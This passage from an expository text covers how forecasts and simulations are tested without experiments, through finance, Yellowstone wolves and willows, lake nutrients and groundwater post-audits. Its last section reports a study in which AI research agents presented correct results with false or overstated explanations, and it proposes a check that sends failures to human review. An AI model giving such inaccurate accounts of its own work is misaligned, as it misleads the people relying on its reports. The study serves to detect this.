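Financial markets provide some of the best evidence of reflexivity, because traders can act on published research. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 signals that had predicted stock returns in 80 studies. For most signals, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest.

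| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| Sample used in the original study | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the sample but before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

McLean and Pontiff used a regression to compare each signal with its own earlier record, and found that returns were 26 percent lower after the sample ended and 58 percent lower after publication. Backtest overfitting should show up as soon as the original sample ends, whereas most traders learn about a signal only when a journal publishes it. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at most 26 percentage points of the decline to statistical bias. The bias could account for less, because some traders may have read an early draft and acted on it before publication. This leaves at least 32 points for traders' response to publication.

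Other evidence suggests that traders caused the decline. After publication, trading volume rose in the affected shares, and short sellers bet more heavily against those the signal predicted would do badly. Returns fell less where trading on the signal was costly or risky. Returns also fell more for signals with higher original returns, but this is weaker evidence because overfitting would produce the same pattern.

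The split between statistical bias and the effect of publication is less certain. In McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, which covered 82 signals, returns were only about 10 percent lower outside the original sample and 35 percent lower after publication. The estimated bias more than doubled between that draft and the final version, while the estimated effect of publication rose less, from about 25 to 32 percentage points. Publication almost certainly reduced returns, but the signals kept some value on average.

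### What does a failed forecast prove?

When a public forecast fails, the model may have been wrong, or people may have acted on a correct warning and changed the outcome. Palacio-Vera points out that a self-fulfilling forecast can also make a false theory look correct. Both theories can still be tested, but the test has to account for how people responded to the forecast.

In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if neither the government nor individuals changed their behaviour. Britain locked down a week later and had recorded roughly 40,000 deaths by the summer. Because behaviour did change, the lower figure neither refutes nor confirms the estimate. A better test would run the model with the actual fall in social contact and compare its predictions with the timing and number of infections.

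A forecaster can prevent people from reacting to a forecast by sealing it. For example, the forecaster can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the forecast file, and release the file after the outcome. Anyone can then recompute the code to check that the forecaster didn't change the file. But a dishonest forecaster could seal a hundred different forecasts and open only the best, so someone has to count the sealed forecasts. Sealing a forecast also measures only its accuracy when nobody sees it. In the inflation example, a sealed forecast of 3 would be perfect, but publishing it would produce an error of 1.5 points.

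To measure how publishing a forecast affects inflation, a forecaster could toss a coin each quarter to decide whether to publish the forecast or keep it sealed. Suppose publication lowers inflation by 1 percentage point on average, and other influences move it with a standard deviation of 2 points. Detecting the effect with 80 percent power would take about 126 quarters, or 31 years, even if the quarters were independent.

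Forecasts conditional on policy are more useful to governments. An economist might predict inflation of 3 percent if the central bank holds its rate at 4 percent, and 2 percent if it raises the rate to 5. Stating the conditions in advance makes it harder to blame a failure on policy afterwards. However, economists can check only one of these forecasts against an outcome, and doing so does not confirm the difference of 1 percentage point between them. The forecasts are also conditional only on policy, so households and firms may still react to the published figures.

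Trading profits are an imperfect test of forecasting accuracy, even though traders lose money when they are wrong and can keep their forecasts secret. Profits depend on being more accurate than the market, so a correct forecast of 5 percent inflation earns nothing if prices already reflect it. Profits can also come from luck or be a reward for taking risks. By the power formula used earlier, it takes 49 years to show reliably that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, about the stock market's long-run figure, has a positive average return above the risk-free rate. With a ratio of 2, it takes about two years, if the strategy's returns are close to normally distributed and other traders don't discover it in the meantime.

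Large traders can also cause the price changes they predict. In September 1992, Soros's fund made about $1 billion by betting that Britain would stop supporting the pound. Its bet was worth roughly $10 billion, and selling on that scale added to the pressure on the currency, so we can't tell from the profit alone how much of the fall Soros foresaw and how much he helped cause.

### Where reflexivity is weak

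Reflexivity is probably a minor problem for many macroeconomic forecasts. Most have little influence because dozens of others are published alongside them, and no forecast can change how much a country produced last quarter. Suppose the reaction in the inflation example were 0.05*f* instead of 0.5*f*. Publishing a forecast of 3 would then lead to inflation of 2.85 percent. If other causes produced a typical error of 1.5 points, this reaction would add only 1 percent to the mean squared error. The shortage of independent outcomes would be a much greater obstacle to verification.

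People are likely to react more strongly to a forecast when a central bank publishes it, or when investors are already worried about a crisis. The reaction could also grow if most firms and governments came to trust and rely on one model. Its track record from when few people used it might then be a poor guide to its later performance.

Trees and insects do not respond to forecasts, so reflexivity in ecology works only through people. After zoologists described a Chinese cave gecko, *Goniurosaurus luii*, in 1999, collectors wiped it out where the zoologists had found it. More routinely, if scientists predict that a fish stock will collapse, the government may cut quotas and the stock may recover. Scientists can often allow for this by rerunning the model with the actual catch, if fishing crews report it honestly.

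## Why do disputes in ecology last even where experiments are possible?

Ecologists run most of their controlled experiments on small plots for a few seasons, but many of their longest disputes concern whole landscapes over decades. They cannot, for example, test the effects of returning wolves to Yellowstone National Park by comparing several identical parks with wolves to several without.

### Small plots and large claims

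In 1988, Kareiva and Andersen found that nearly half of the field experiments they reviewed used plots no more than a metre across. Estes and colleagues (2018) examined 348 observational studies from 2004 to 2014 and found that most observations covered a square metre or less and lasted no more than a year. Such studies miss changes that happen slowly or over a large area. A two-year experiment can show that a fence helps willow shoots survive, but it is too short to show whether the shoots grow into thickets that attract beavers, or whether the beavers' dams then raise the water table.

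Ecologists who study whole hillsides or lakes usually have too few of them. Suppose a researcher burns one hillside, leaves another unburnt and counts seedlings in fifty squares on each. A statistical test on the hundred counts can show that the hillsides differ, but not that the fire caused the difference, because they probably differed before it. Analysing repeated measurements of one treated unit as if they came from many treated units is called *pseudoreplication*. Hurlbert, who popularised the term in 1984, found it in 27 percent of 176 published experiments, and in 48 percent of those that used statistical tests.

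A *before-after-control-impact* (BACI) design is the ecologists' version of difference-in-differences. For example, a researcher measures willows before and after wolves arrive, in a valley the wolves enter and in one they don't, and compares the changes. With only one valley of each kind, this has the same weakness as comparing New Jersey with Pennsylvania, because the two valleys might have changed differently even without wolves. Elk herds allow more comparisons, because wolves reached some areas and not others. *Ecosystem Scale Declines in Elk Recruitment and Population Growth with Wolf Colonization* used a BACI design to make them. It notes that elk numbers fell by more than 50 percent in some areas, whereas models had predicted declines of 5 to 30 percent.

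### Wolves, elk and willows in Yellowstone

A *trophic cascade* is an effect of predators that passes down the food chain to plants. By the 1920s, people had wiped out Yellowstone's wolves and most of its cougars. Elk then ate the willows along small streams, and beavers, which need willows for food and dams, moved away. Without dams, the streams cut deeper and the water table sank below the willows' roots. The government brought wolves back in 1995 and 1996, and many people expected the whole sequence to reverse.

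Hobbs, Cooper and colleagues began an experiment in 2001 to find out whether it would. They chose four sites on small streams, fenced eight plots against browsing animals, and built artificial beaver dams beside some of the fenced and some of the unfenced plots (DeLoss 2024, *Apex predators not a quick fix for restoring ecosystems*). In 2009 they added 21 unfenced plots to check that their sites were typical. Willows with both a fence and a dam grew more than three times as tall as willows with neither. In their 2024 paper, Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the return of predators had produced only a weak cascade.

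This is strong evidence that browsing and lack of water both held the willows back. The evidence about wolves is less direct, because the researchers controlled the fences and the water but not the predators. They reasoned that if predators had reduced browsing enough to restore the willows, the open plots would have caught up. Hobbs told DeLoss that he could not rule out a recovery over the next 40 years.

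Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025), in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, used the same willow heights and found a strong cascade. On the unfenced plots, average height rose from 92 cm in 2001 to 192 cm in 2020. They converted each plant's height *h*, in metres, into an estimated crown volume *V*, in cubic metres, with a formula that Kauffman and Cummings had fitted to about fifty other willows:

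ln *V* = 3.2511 ln *h* − 1.1763

Under this formula, doubling a willow's height multiplies its volume by 2^3.25, or about 9.5. The average volume rose from 0.3 to 4.8 cubic metres, a sixteenfold increase. Applying the formula to the two average heights would have given an elevenfold increase. The sixteenfold figure is higher because Ripple and colleagues estimated each plant's volume before averaging, and some willows had evidently grown much taller than the rest. A willow 3 metres tall counts for as much as 36 willows 1 metre tall.

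They then compared the increase with 114 results from a worldwide meta-analysis of trophic cascades. Their paper ranked Yellowstone above 82 percent of them, and a later correction changed the figure to about 98 percent.

| | Hobbs and colleagues | Ripple and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Height | Crown volume, estimated from height |
| Main comparison | Open plots with fenced and dammed plots | Open plots in 2020 with open plots in 2001 |
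| Standard for a strong cascade | Willows recover without fences or dams | A large proportional change by the standards of other cascades |
| Conclusion | Weak | Strong |

### The critique and the reply

MacNulty, Cooper (who had helped run the willow experiment) and colleagues objected to almost every step of Kauffman and Cummings's analysis in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade* (2025). They called the volume formula circular because Kauffman and Cummings had calculated each willow's volume from its height and two widths, then used height to predict that volume.

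This objection is only half right. The exponent of 3.25 contains information about how willows widen as they grow, because if they grew taller without growing wider, volume would rise in direct proportion to height and the exponent would be 1. But Ripple and colleagues applied the formula to heights alone, so their volumes add no information about the Yellowstone plots beyond the heights themselves. The sixteenfold increase in volume was calculated from heights that more than doubled, so it can't be additional evidence that the willows grew taller.

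MacNulty and colleagues also argued that the formula assumes a dome-shaped crown, while heavily browsed willows are lopsided and full of gaps. Kauffman and Cummings had themselves warned against using it on moderately or heavily browsed plants. But if the formula overstated every volume by the same proportion, the error would cancel when Ripple and colleagues divided the 2020 average by the 2001 average. The result would be inflated only if that proportion grew over time. MacNulty and colleagues think it probably did, but they support this with photographs rather than crown measurements.

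Their most damaging point is that the averages for 2001 and 2020 covered different sets of plots. Of the 22 plots measured in 2020, only three had measurements from 2001. Suppose willows on those three plots were 1 metre tall in both years, and willows on the other 19 were 2 metres tall in both years. No willow has grown, but the average height rises from 1 metre to 1.86 metres, and the estimated volume rises more than eightfold.

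Some willows did grow. At one site on Blacktail Deer Creek, Ripple and colleagues report that unfenced willows grew from 68 cm in 2002 to 165 cm in 2020, while fenced ones grew from 85 to 195 cm. The fence made little difference there, which suggests that browsing had eased. But MacNulty and colleagues show that hardly any willows have returned in some other places, including another part of the same creek.

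The critics add that the worldwide meta-analysis assumed plant communities had reached a steady state by the end of each study, whereas Yellowstone's willows were still changing. Ripple's team prepared a reply, and Spalding (2025) reported its main points in *Yellowstone's Wolves And The Controversy Racking Ecologists Right Now*. The team said that field measurements supported both the formula and the crown shape, and that it was asking a different question from studies of height. It also said that the same complaints about data collection could apply to every other analysis of Yellowstone's cascades. If so, that is a reason to trust those analyses less, but it doesn't make the 2001 and 2020 averages comparable.

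### What reduced the elk?

Even a perfect measure of willow growth would not show how much of the growth wolves caused. According to Mountain Journal's *Have wolves saved aspen trees in Yellowstone National Park*, the northern elk herd fell from 17,000 in 1995 to 6,673 in 2022. Hunters killed more of these elk than wolves did between 1995 and 2004, and cougars probably also killed more than wolves did between 1998 and 2004. Grizzly bears, which kill many elk calves, were also increasing. UC Santa Cruz's *What happens to ecosystems when you restore iconic top predators?* (2025) describes a review of more than 170 papers on large carnivore recovery in North America. Chris Wilmers, who co-wrote the review, told Mountain Journal that most ecologists think predators contributed to the decline in elk, but nobody has yet worked out how much.

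Meanwhile, the number of bison grew. *Bite-DNA Shows Substantial Browsing on Willows (Salix spp.) by North American Bison* confirms that bison eat a lot of willow. Yellowstone's predators rarely attack them. Wolves might therefore have greatly reduced browsing by elk while bison replaced much of it. A fence that keeps out both animals can't show which is responsible for the browsing.

The same researchers disagree about Yellowstone's aspens, again largely because of sampling. Ecologists often measured the five tallest young trees in each stand. Suppose five saplings in a stand of 100 grow from 50 cm to 3 metres while the rest stay at 50 cm. The average height of the five tallest rises sixfold, but the average of all 100 rises by 25 percent. MacNulty (2024), in *Non-random sampling measures the occurrence but not the strength*, accepts that the method can detect new growth but argues that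 it exaggerates how much there is.

In 2025, Painter and colleagues reported that the density of aspen saplings had increased 152-fold since 1998. MacNulty's team recalculated the starting density and found a 17.5-fold increase, ScienceAlert reported. A thesis from MacNulty's laboratory then showed from aerial photographs that 73 aspen stands had shrunk by an average of 59 percent between 1991 and 2020. Painter replied that old trees were dying, so stands would look smaller even if young trees were replacing them. Saplings could have increased while the stands shrank, since one team counted young trees and the other measured the area under the canopy.

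Studies of wolves elsewhere have not settled the dispute. *Do Wolves Protect Forests?*, which examined wolves returning to northern Wisconsin, describes the evidence that large carnivores cause cascades as relatively weak and notes that critics have found flaws in the methods of most studies of these cascades.

### Many analysts and small samples

Like the teams of economists described earlier, ecologists with no stake in a dispute get different answers from the same data. For *Same data, different analysts* (2025), Gould, Fraser and colleagues gave two unpublished datasets to 246 analysts in 174 teams. Analysts used the first, on the growth of blue tit nestlings, to test whether chicks with more siblings grow less. They used the second, on eucalyptus seedlings, to test whether grass cover affects how many seedlings appear.

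The blue tit teams produced 141 usable estimates. The average estimate showed that chicks with more siblings clearly grew less, but individual estimates ranged from a large effect to almost none, and a few were significant in the opposite direction. The 85 eucalyptus estimates averaged close to zero. Most fell between weakly negative and weakly positive, about a third were significant in one direction or the other, and several lay far from the rest.

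Gould and colleagues mostly could not explain why the teams' results varied. Teams that chose unusual variables, or whose methods reviewers rated poorly, were no more likely than others to get an unusual result, so a reader could not have identified the outliers by judging the quality of the methods. The blue tit result still supports a conclusion, because most teams agreed on the direction of the effect. In the eucalyptus case, a single team could easily have published a significant effect that most others would not have found.

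Small samples make this worse. Yang, van Zwet and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale in silico replication of ecological and evolutionary studies*, cite an analysis of 87 meta-analyses in which statistical power averaged an estimated 15 percent and studies overstated effects about fourfold. Low power leads to exaggeration when journals favour significant results. At 15 percent power, the true effect is only about 0.92 standard errors, but an estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. Every significant estimate in the right direction is therefore more than twice the true effect, and the average one is about 2.7 times as large. Studies with even less power exaggerate more. Raising power from 15 to 80 percent would take about nine times as much data, which is hard to collect on a rare bird or a particular valley.

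Yang and colleagues also used 88,218 results from 12,927 studies to estimate how often an exact repetition of a published study would find a significant effect in the same direction. The chance was 38 percent for a result that had only just reached significance at the 5 percent level and 75 percent for one with a p-value of 0.001. These figures are upper limits, because they assume that researchers published everything they found and that the repetition would match the original in every respect, although an actual repetition would take place in another year, with different weather.

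### Different mechanisms, the same curve

More data would not have helped much to settle another dispute, about why some species are common and others rare. Most ecologists explained this through niches, the differences in what species need and how they compete. In 2001, Stephen Hubbell proposed a *neutral theory*, in which every tree in a forest has the same chances of dying and reproducing, whatever its species. Under this theory, species become common or rare by luck, and new ones occasionally appear.

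The theory predicts how many species will have *n* individuals across a large region:

θ*x*ⁿ/*n*

Here θ measures the region's diversity and *x* is a number slightly below 1. If θ is 50, about 50 species will have one individual, 25 will have two and 17 will have three. Real forests roughly fit this pattern. But Ronald Fisher had derived the same curve in 1943 from statistical assumptions that did not depend on whether species were equal.

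Ecologists spent several years comparing how well different models fit data from a well-studied plot of tropical forest on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. In 2003, McGill reported that a lognormal curve, which many other theories can produce, fitted better than the neutral one. Later that year, Volkov, Hubbell and colleagues solved the neutral model exactly and reported that it fitted slightly better than the lognormal. In 2005, Volkov and colleagues showed that a model in which rare species have an advantage fitted about as well. Chisholm and Pacala proved in 2010 that niche and neutral models predict nearly identical curves when there are many species, so ecologists cannot tell the models apart by comparing these fits.

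Changes in tree populations over time can help show whether chance alone or differences between species shape a forest. Suppose 2 percent of trees die each year and chance alone decides what replaces them. Over 25 years, a species with 1,000 trees would typically gain or lose about 32 trees (√(2 × 0.02 × 25 × 1,000)), or 3 percent. When Chisholm and colleagues followed more than 4,000 tree species in 12 forests for 6 to 28 years, they found large fluctuations that fitted models in which changes in the environment play a central role. This is good evidence against pure chance, but it doesn't show which differences between species matter.

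### The lake with a curtain across it

In 1973, the Canadian ecologist David Schindler persuaded many people with an experiment on one lake. Scientists and detergent makers had been arguing about which nutrient caused the algal blooms that were damaging lakes. Detergents contained phosphorus, but experiments in bottles suggested that carbon limited the growth of algae. Schindler had already added phosphorus and nitrogen to a whole lake with very little carbon in its water, and the algae bloomed anyway because the lake took in carbon dioxide from the air. The bottle experiments were misleading because they used too little water and ran for too short a time.

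For the 1973 experiment, Schindler's team divided Lake 226, in northwestern Ontario, with a plastic curtain. They added carbon and nitrogen to both halves and phosphorus to only one. The half with phosphorus turned green with algae while the other stayed clear, and the difference was obvious in an aerial photograph.

By Hurlbert's standard, this experiment had one treated unit and one control, so no amount of sampling within each half could support a significance test of the treatment. It was still convincing because the two halves shared the same weather and history, and halves of a lake rarely diverge so far within months by chance. Evidence from another lake supported the result, since its algae declined after Schindler stopped adding phosphorus but kept adding nitrogen and carbon. Canada had begun restricting phosphates in detergents in 1970, before the lake was divided, and the photograph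 became a standard argument for restrictions elsewhere. Yellowstone has no comparable evidence because its willows responded slowly and unevenly, and no barrier divides the land with wolves from the land without them.

The Lake 226 experiment did not show whether reducing nitrogen would help, because neither half of the lake received phosphorus without nitrogen. Schindler and colleagues addressed this in 2008 with 37 years of data from Lake 227. They had kept adding phosphorus to that lake, but began adding less nitrogen in 1975 and stopped adding it in 1990. The lake stayed green because some cyanobacteria can take nitrogen from the air, and the team concluded that controlling nitrogen would not prevent blooms.

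Scott and McCarthy reanalysed data from a small Canadian lake in 2010 and reported that nitrogen and algae had declined after nitrogen additions stopped, so cyanobacteria had not fully replaced the missing nitrogen. Conley and colleagues argued in 2009 for controlling both nitrogen and phosphorus, partly because nitrogen often limits algae in estuaries and coastal waters downstream. Participants in the dispute disagreed about how long cyanobacteria take to make up for lost nitrogen and whether a small Canadian lake is a good guide to a large shallow lake or an estuary, though few doubted that reducing phosphorus helps many lakes.

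### Forecasting lakes, leaves and ticks

Some ecologists now test their models with live forecasts, as meteorologists do. The National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON) collects standardised measurements at 81 sites across the United States. Since 2021, the Ecological Forecasting Initiative has invited anyone to predict these measurements before NEON collects them. The targets are the temperature, oxygen and algae in lakes and streams, the exchange of carbon and water between land and air, the greenness of leaves, and the numbers of beetles and ticks.

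Forecasters submit probabilities, and the organisers compare them with simple baselines using the continuous ranked probability score, which weather forecasters also use. One baseline is climatology, which predicts the usual value for that site and date in earlier years. Another is persistence, which predicts no change, like the no-change forecast for exchange rates.

Many models fail to beat these baselines. Olsson, Carey and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100,000 forecasts for seven lakes in 2023, made 1 to 30 days ahead. Only 10 of 29 models outperformed the baselines for water temperature, and 6 of 15 for dissolved oxygen. For temperature, the best forecasts generally came from models that simulate physical processes or use air temperature, and their advantage shrank at longer time horizons. Thomas and colleagues (2023) separately tested a physical model on six NEON lakes and found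 it more accurate than a simple baseline up to 35 days ahead. The model's typical error grew from 0.61°C at one day to 2.17°C at 35 days.

These scores arrive much faster than evidence about wolves, but a year of 30-day forecasts covers only about twelve separate periods for each lake, and neighbouring lakes have similar weather. Olsson and colleagues also found that forecasts were most skilful at lakes where conditions in 2023 differed most from earlier years, because climatology did badly there. The same models could appear less skilful in a more ordinary year.

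## Can a simulation be validated when its system cannot be experimented on?

Ecologists can score a 30-day forecast of a lake's temperature within weeks, but a town that wants to know how far its wells will lower the water table by 2055 can't wait for the outcome. It has to rely on a simulation, a program that calculates step by step how a system will change. Modellers use *verification* narrowly, to mean checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and *validation* to mean checking that the equations describe the world.

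Suppose a program assumes that a tank drains at a rate proportional to the depth of water in it. Starting from a depth of 1, the exact solution after one unit of time is 0.368. A simple numerical method gives 0.349 with ten steps and 0.358 with twenty. Doubling the steps halves the error, as expected, so the code probably solves the equation correctly. But in real tanks the rate is more nearly proportional to the square root of the depth, which this check can't reveal. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, concluded that modellers can verify a program with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the bottleneck.

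### Confirmed but never proved

*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argued that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the result. An aquifer, a layer of rock or sand that holds water, is an open system. Hydrologists measure how easily water flows through it at a few points and have to guess the rest. Drilling enough holes to measure everything could change the flow.

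If a forecast fails, the theory or any of these guesses may be wrong. If it succeeds, the model may still be wrong, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel out. Oreskes and colleagues therefore say that successful forecasts can *confirm* a model but not prove it. Confirmation makes the model more probable, especially if the forecasts are numerous and varied.

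The logical part of this argument applies to all science, as Oreskes and colleagues accept. It applies to the theory of gravity as much as to a groundwater model, so it gives no reason to trust the model less than the theory. Open systems differ because of their practical difficulties. A physicist can shield an experiment and change one thing at a time, and errors that cancel under one setting will usually stop cancelling under another. A hydrologist has only one aquifer to study and must rely on whatever rain and pumping happen to occur.

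Even so, researchers can sometimes learn how far to trust predictions about an open system. The atmosphere is an open system, and forecasters know quite precisely how reliable a three-day forecast is because they have checked thousands. Those checks don't prove that a model is true, and they were possible only because similar outcomes kept occurring.

In *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (1992), Konikow and Bredehoeft argued that hydrologists should drop the words "validation" and "verification". The US Geological Survey agreed, and in its *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) it told staff to use terms such as "history matching", while admitting that a new word would not change how much confidence a model deserved.

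### Many settings, one fit

Suppose an epidemic model has two parameters, the number of people an infected person meets each day and the chance of infecting each one. Case counts determine only their product, say 0.2 new infections a day, so ten contacts at 2 percent fit as well as twenty at 1 percent. If masks halve the chance of infection, both versions predict 0.1 new infections a day. But if the government limits everyone to ten contacts a day, the ten-contact version predicts no change and the twenty-contact version predicts that infections will fall by half. A survey of how many people each person meets would help to choose between the versions, but more case counts would not.

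Many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, a problem hydrologists call *equifinality*. In 1988, Freyberg described an exercise in which nine groups of graduate students modelled an invented aquifer. They knew the exact water levels at 16 wells and had to forecast the levels at six pumping wells after engineers lined the river bed. How well a group fitted the known levels was unrelated to how well it forecast the new ones.

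Hunt, Fienen and White (2019), in *Revisiting “An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction” After 30 Years*, rebuilt the aquifer and fitted a simple model with two unknowns: recharge (the water that soaks down into the aquifer) and conductivity (how easily water flows through it). Extra recharge raises the water table and extra conductivity lowers it, so water levels mainly constrain the ratio of the two. The fitting program gave a different answer for each starting guess.

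| Recharge (mm a day) | Conductivity (m a day) | RMSE on known levels | RMSE of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.234 | 9.40 | 0.49 m | 2.52 m |
| 0.263 | 10.71 | 0.48 m | 3.09 m |
| 0.308 | 12.70 | 0.48 m | 3.92 m |
| 0.319 | 13.17 | 0.48 m | 4.11 m |

The true recharge was 0.138 mm a day, and the true conductivity averaged 6.69 m a day. One measurement of water flow solved the problem, which no number of extra wells would have done. It brought the recharge estimate within 0.2 percent of the true value and cut the forecast error to 0.88 m.

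Hunt and colleagues then let conductivity vary across 70 points, which allowed an almost perfect fit. When the program penalised differences in conductivity between points, the forecast error fell to 0.29 m. Without the penalty, the model fitted the known levels even more closely, but the forecast error rose to 1.32 m.

### What post-audits found

A post-audit compares an old forecast with what happened. In central Arizona, hydrologists fitted a model to about forty years of records and forecast how far water levels would fall from 1965 to 1974. Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, checked the forecast at 77 wells and found that it overstated the declines by 73 feet on average, with a standard deviation of 47 feet. A wrong assumption about total pumping could explain the average error. But the largest errors were not where the pumping assumption was worst, so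 the model probably had other faults, such as leaving out the sinking of the land.

Another model, fitted to data from 1971 and 1972, predicted that groundwater in part of Colorado's Arkansas River valley would become 2 to 3 percent saltier each year, or 22 to 34 percent over a decade. Konikow and Person (1985), in *Assessment of long-term salinity changes in an irrigated stream-aquifer system*, found no significant net change in salinity by 1982. The river happened to be getting saltier while the researchers collected their original data. Person and Konikow (1986), in *Recalibration and predictive reliability of a solute-transport model*, concluded that one year of data had been enough to fit the model to water levels, but that fitting it to salinity took at least four years.

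For a Florida wellfield, modellers simulated 75 days of maximum pumping without recharge and presented the result as the worst case, which the permitting agency accepted. Stewart and Langevin (1999), in *Post audit of a numerical prediction of wellfield drawdown*, found that water levels fell at least twice as far as predicted over twelve years. The parameter values had been reasonable, but the modellers had assumed that levels would settle within days. Motz calculated for the Cross Bar Ranch wellfield, also in Florida, that levels in the pumped aquifer appear to settle after about five days but take about 2,800 days to settle fully, so a month of monitoring would have seemed to support the modellers' assumption.

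A 1965 model of Nebraska's Blue River basin forecast the 1982 declines in groundwater levels fairly well because two errors offset each other, according to USGS's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources*. The modellers had greatly underestimated pumping and also underestimated how much water the aquifer releases when its level falls. With the true pumping, the model would have predicted much larger declines than occurred.

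A forecast can hold up despite equifinality if it barely depends on the parameters that the data leave undetermined. *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions* (2023) examined a model that had predicted fairly accurately how much water the builders of a motorway at Silkeborg, Denmark, would need to pump out, although the uncertainty estimates were too low. In one version of the model, the data barely constrained how easily water moves vertically through a layer of sand, and the 95 percent limits for that parameter were more than 80 powers of ten apart.

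Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits in which no model had forecast accurately. But hydrologists audit few of their models, and those few aren't a random sample, so the overall failure rate is unknown. The causes of failure are more informative. USGS reports that modellers commonly fitted their models to too short a period, before heavier pumping made other processes important. This resembles the Lucas critique, except that the critique concerns people, who change their behaviour in response to what they expect.

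### Adequate for what?

Many modellers reply that a model needs only to be adequate for a stated purpose, a view the philosopher Wendy Parker has defended. The Florida model fits this view well, since Stewart and Langevin judged it reasonable for predicting the short-term effects of pumping but inappropriate for the long term. Climate scientists have applied the same standard. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

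This standard is useful only if someone sets the purpose and the tolerable error before the test. Otherwise a modeller who misses by 70 feet can decide that 70 feet was good enough. Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that the standard can also fail when one group produces data and another uses them.

A model's adequacy is hardest to show for conditions that nobody has observed. If a town plans to triple its pumping, records of light pumping can't show whether the model is adequate for the plan. The modeller has to argue that the same processes will dominate. That argument is fairly strong for the parts of a model that follow from physics, such as the conservation of water, but weak for a coefficient fitted to a decade of light pumping. Climate modellers face the same difficulty, although they can now compare some old projections with the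 warming that followed.

### Four tests and what they miss

The most common test is to withhold part of the record and predict it. Oreskes and colleagues object that modellers usually find a poor match and adjust the model again, so the withheld data become part of the fitting. Even if modellers don't readjust the model, the withheld data may cover conditions too similar to those used for fitting. Withholding a few months of the Colorado data would probably not have exposed the error, because salinity was rising throughout. A stricter version fits the model to dry years and tests it on wet ones, but it still can't test the model under conditions outside the range of the record.

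Modellers can also test a model against patterns they did not use to tune it. For example, they might check whether a model tuned to water levels also predicts the flow of a river. If a wrong model has a 20 percent chance of matching any one pattern, it has a 0.8 percent chance of matching three independent ones. But if all three patterns have the same cause, the chance may stay near 20 percent. Modellers also usually know the patterns in advance, and may have rejected earlier versions of the model that failed to match them.

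A third option is to generate artificial data from known parameters and see whether the fitting method recovers them, as in Freyberg's aquifer. A method that fails under these ideal conditions is unlikely to work in the field. Success is weaker evidence, because the model that generates the data usually has the same structure as the model being fitted, and the real system may have a different one. Hunt and colleagues reduced this weakness by giving their fitted model the wrong shape for the bottom of the aquifer.

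Finally, several teams can build models independently and compare the results. If the results disagree, at least some of the models are wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because teams share data, textbooks and sometimes code, so their models can share errors. Ten models whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for pooling countries.

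### Economies made of simulated households

Oreskes and colleagues expected their argument to apply to many economic models too. An agent-based model simulates individual households, firms and banks that follow simple rules, then adds up their decisions. In 2023, Poledna, Miess and colleagues reported that such a model of the Austrian economy could compete with VAR and DSGE models in out-of-sample forecasts. This was a real achievement, since economists had mostly used agent-based models for illustration. But economists can't reliably rank models of similar accuracy from a few dozen quarters of data, and a good forecast would not show that real firms follow the simulated rules.

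A simulation can match the inflation rate even if its pricing rules are wrong. Inflation is 1 percent a quarter whether 25 percent of firms raise their prices by 4 percent each quarter or 50 percent raise them by 2 percent. Matching other patterns as well may not help much, because very different models can produce an economy with many small firms and a few giants, just as different theories of forests produce the same curve of common and rare species. A test on artificial data generated by the model would at least show whether the available statistics could recover the rules if the model were true.

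One advantage of agent-based models is that modellers can check many of the rules directly. For example, price records from thousands of shops would quickly show whether firms make frequent small price changes or rare large ones. But a model with correct rules for single firms can still get their interactions wrong, and the Lucas critique applies to these rules too.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

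AI systems that do research can also get a result right but explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied 28 attempts by AI agents to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, from the arrival times of light in a simulated detector. In seven attempts, the data the agent presented supported its result, but its explanation was false or overstated.

Three of these agents made the same mistake. They measured the share of light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event's duration. At 10 metres, this share averaged 92 percent for electrons and 69 percent for muons, which the agents attributed to a sharper initial burst from electrons. Muons actually produce the sharper burst, with 37 percent of their light arriving in the first nanosecond, against 17 percent for electrons. The electrons' share was higher because their events contained about eight times as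 much light, so a few late photons stretched the duration and left most of the light in the first quarter. At 25 metres, where both kinds of event were faint, the difference in share disappeared.

Eulig proposes a *regime-shift check*:

1. Write down the agent's explanation.
2. Work out which way a comparison should go under a condition that the agent did not use as evidence.
3. Find or generate data for that condition.
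4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the claim before anyone accepts it.

One agent had argued that light from electrons always arrives over a longer period than light from muons, but its own data showed the opposite at 20 and 25 metres. The check caught four of the seven cases. Catching the other three required a measure already known to work, which a scientist making a new discovery would not have.

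Eulig classified the attempts without a second judge and then designed the checks, so the study doesn't show how many new cases the checks would catch. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini 2.5 models, which newer systems have overtaken. Passing a check is weak evidence that an explanation is right, because a wrong explanation can make correct predictions in every condition tested.

The check was easy because Eulig trusted the simulator and could run it again at any distance. When the simulator is in doubt, another run shows only whether the explanation agrees with the simulator, so data for the new condition has to come from the real world. Suppose an AI system finds that households spend 9.5 percent of a brief tax cut, as in the earlier example, and attributes this to habit. If habit is the cause, households would also spend 9.5 percent of a long-lasting tax cut, whereas with forward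 planning they would spend 34.5 percent. Economists could tell the two explanations apart if they could isolate the effect of one long-lasting cut, but a government would have to enact it first.

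## How did climate science reach consensus without controlled experiments?

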